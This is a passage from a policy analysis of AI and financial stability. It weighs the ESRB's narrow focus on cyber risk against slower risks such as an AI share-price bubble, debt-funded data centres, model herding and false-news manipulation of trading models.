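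The speech therefore returned to the market risks that the ESRB had left out of its July warning, and also covered the cyber and geopolitical risks that the warning had included. In November the ECB also published Weistroffer's study of what AI adoption in finance and the wider economy means for financial stability.

### AI share prices

A fall in the share prices of AI companies could harm the financial system even if AI models worked perfectly. In November 2024 the ECB warned of a "bubble" in AI shares that could burst abruptly if companies didn't meet investors' high expectations (Reuters, *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers*, 2024). Cecchetti and colleagues mention this danger only in a footnote, because their report is about how people use AI.

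The damage from a fall would depend on who paid for the investment. Suppose a company builds a data centre for €10 billion, and its value then falls to €6 billion. If the company used only its shareholders' money, the shareholders bear the whole €4 billion loss. If it borrowed €8 billion and can't repay from other income, the shareholders lose their €2 billion and the lenders lose another €2 billion. If those lenders include banks, the banks have less capital for other loans.

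Breeden said in June that large technology companies had so far funded most of their AI investment with their own cash and equity, but that their borrowing was rising rapidly, partly in new and complex forms. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that increased borrowing could make a fall in AI-related prices more harmful to financial stability in future.

Better cyber defences would not reduce this risk, but the ESRB does rate the risk of a market fall in its regular assessments.

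### Whether the ESRB was right to focus on cyber risk

The best argument for the narrow focus is that cyber risk is the most immediate danger. Breeden called it the "most proximate" concern for financial stability in a speech that also covered agents, payments and share prices. In November, Lagarde said AI-amplified cyber threats were the biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

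The evidence supports them on timing. AI models had completed a simulated attack on a company network before the ESRB issued its warning, and agencies reported real AI-assisted attacks within months. If trading firms mostly use agents for research, as Breeden said, the agents probably don't yet control enough money to cause a crash on their own.

A narrow warning is also easier to act on. The ECB could ask banks for plans in six areas by a fixed date because the problem was specific. If the ESRB had listed all 11 features, each authority could have picked the one that suited it.

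However, the nearest danger may not be the largest, and some slower ones need early preparation. New capital rules can take years to agree and apply. To understand herding, authorities would need to know which firms use which models, and they can't collect that information during a crash. Cecchetti and colleagues write that authorities may hold back useful innovation if they regulate too early, but may lose control if they wait too long.

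The dangers also interact. In the bond example, an attacker who knew how the shared model reacts could bet on a lower price and then publish a false news report. All ten funds would sell, and the attacker would profit without breaking into any computers. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which criminals use AI to persuade investors to take a position, then bet against them. In the ESRB's most severe July scenario, a hostile state spreads false information during its attack. If many trading models believed the same false reports, markets could fall before officials could deny them.

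Some remedies for cyber risk could worsen the risks in the ESRB's December report. The ESRB wants European institutions to have access to frontier models, but there are few of them. If a payment product has 100 serious flaws and every bank checks it with the same model, which misses five, all the banks remain exposed to those five. They may also be less careful because the check went well. If half the banks used a second model that also missed 5% of the flaws but made unrelated mistakes, and all the banks shared their findings, they would miss one flaw in 400 on average. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because models learn from similar code and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

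These objections don't justify delaying the warning until the ESRB understood herding, but the ESRB could also have asked supervisors to record which AI models each large institution uses and for which decisions. These records would help a bank respond to an attack and help supervisors find out how many funds would sell on the same signal.
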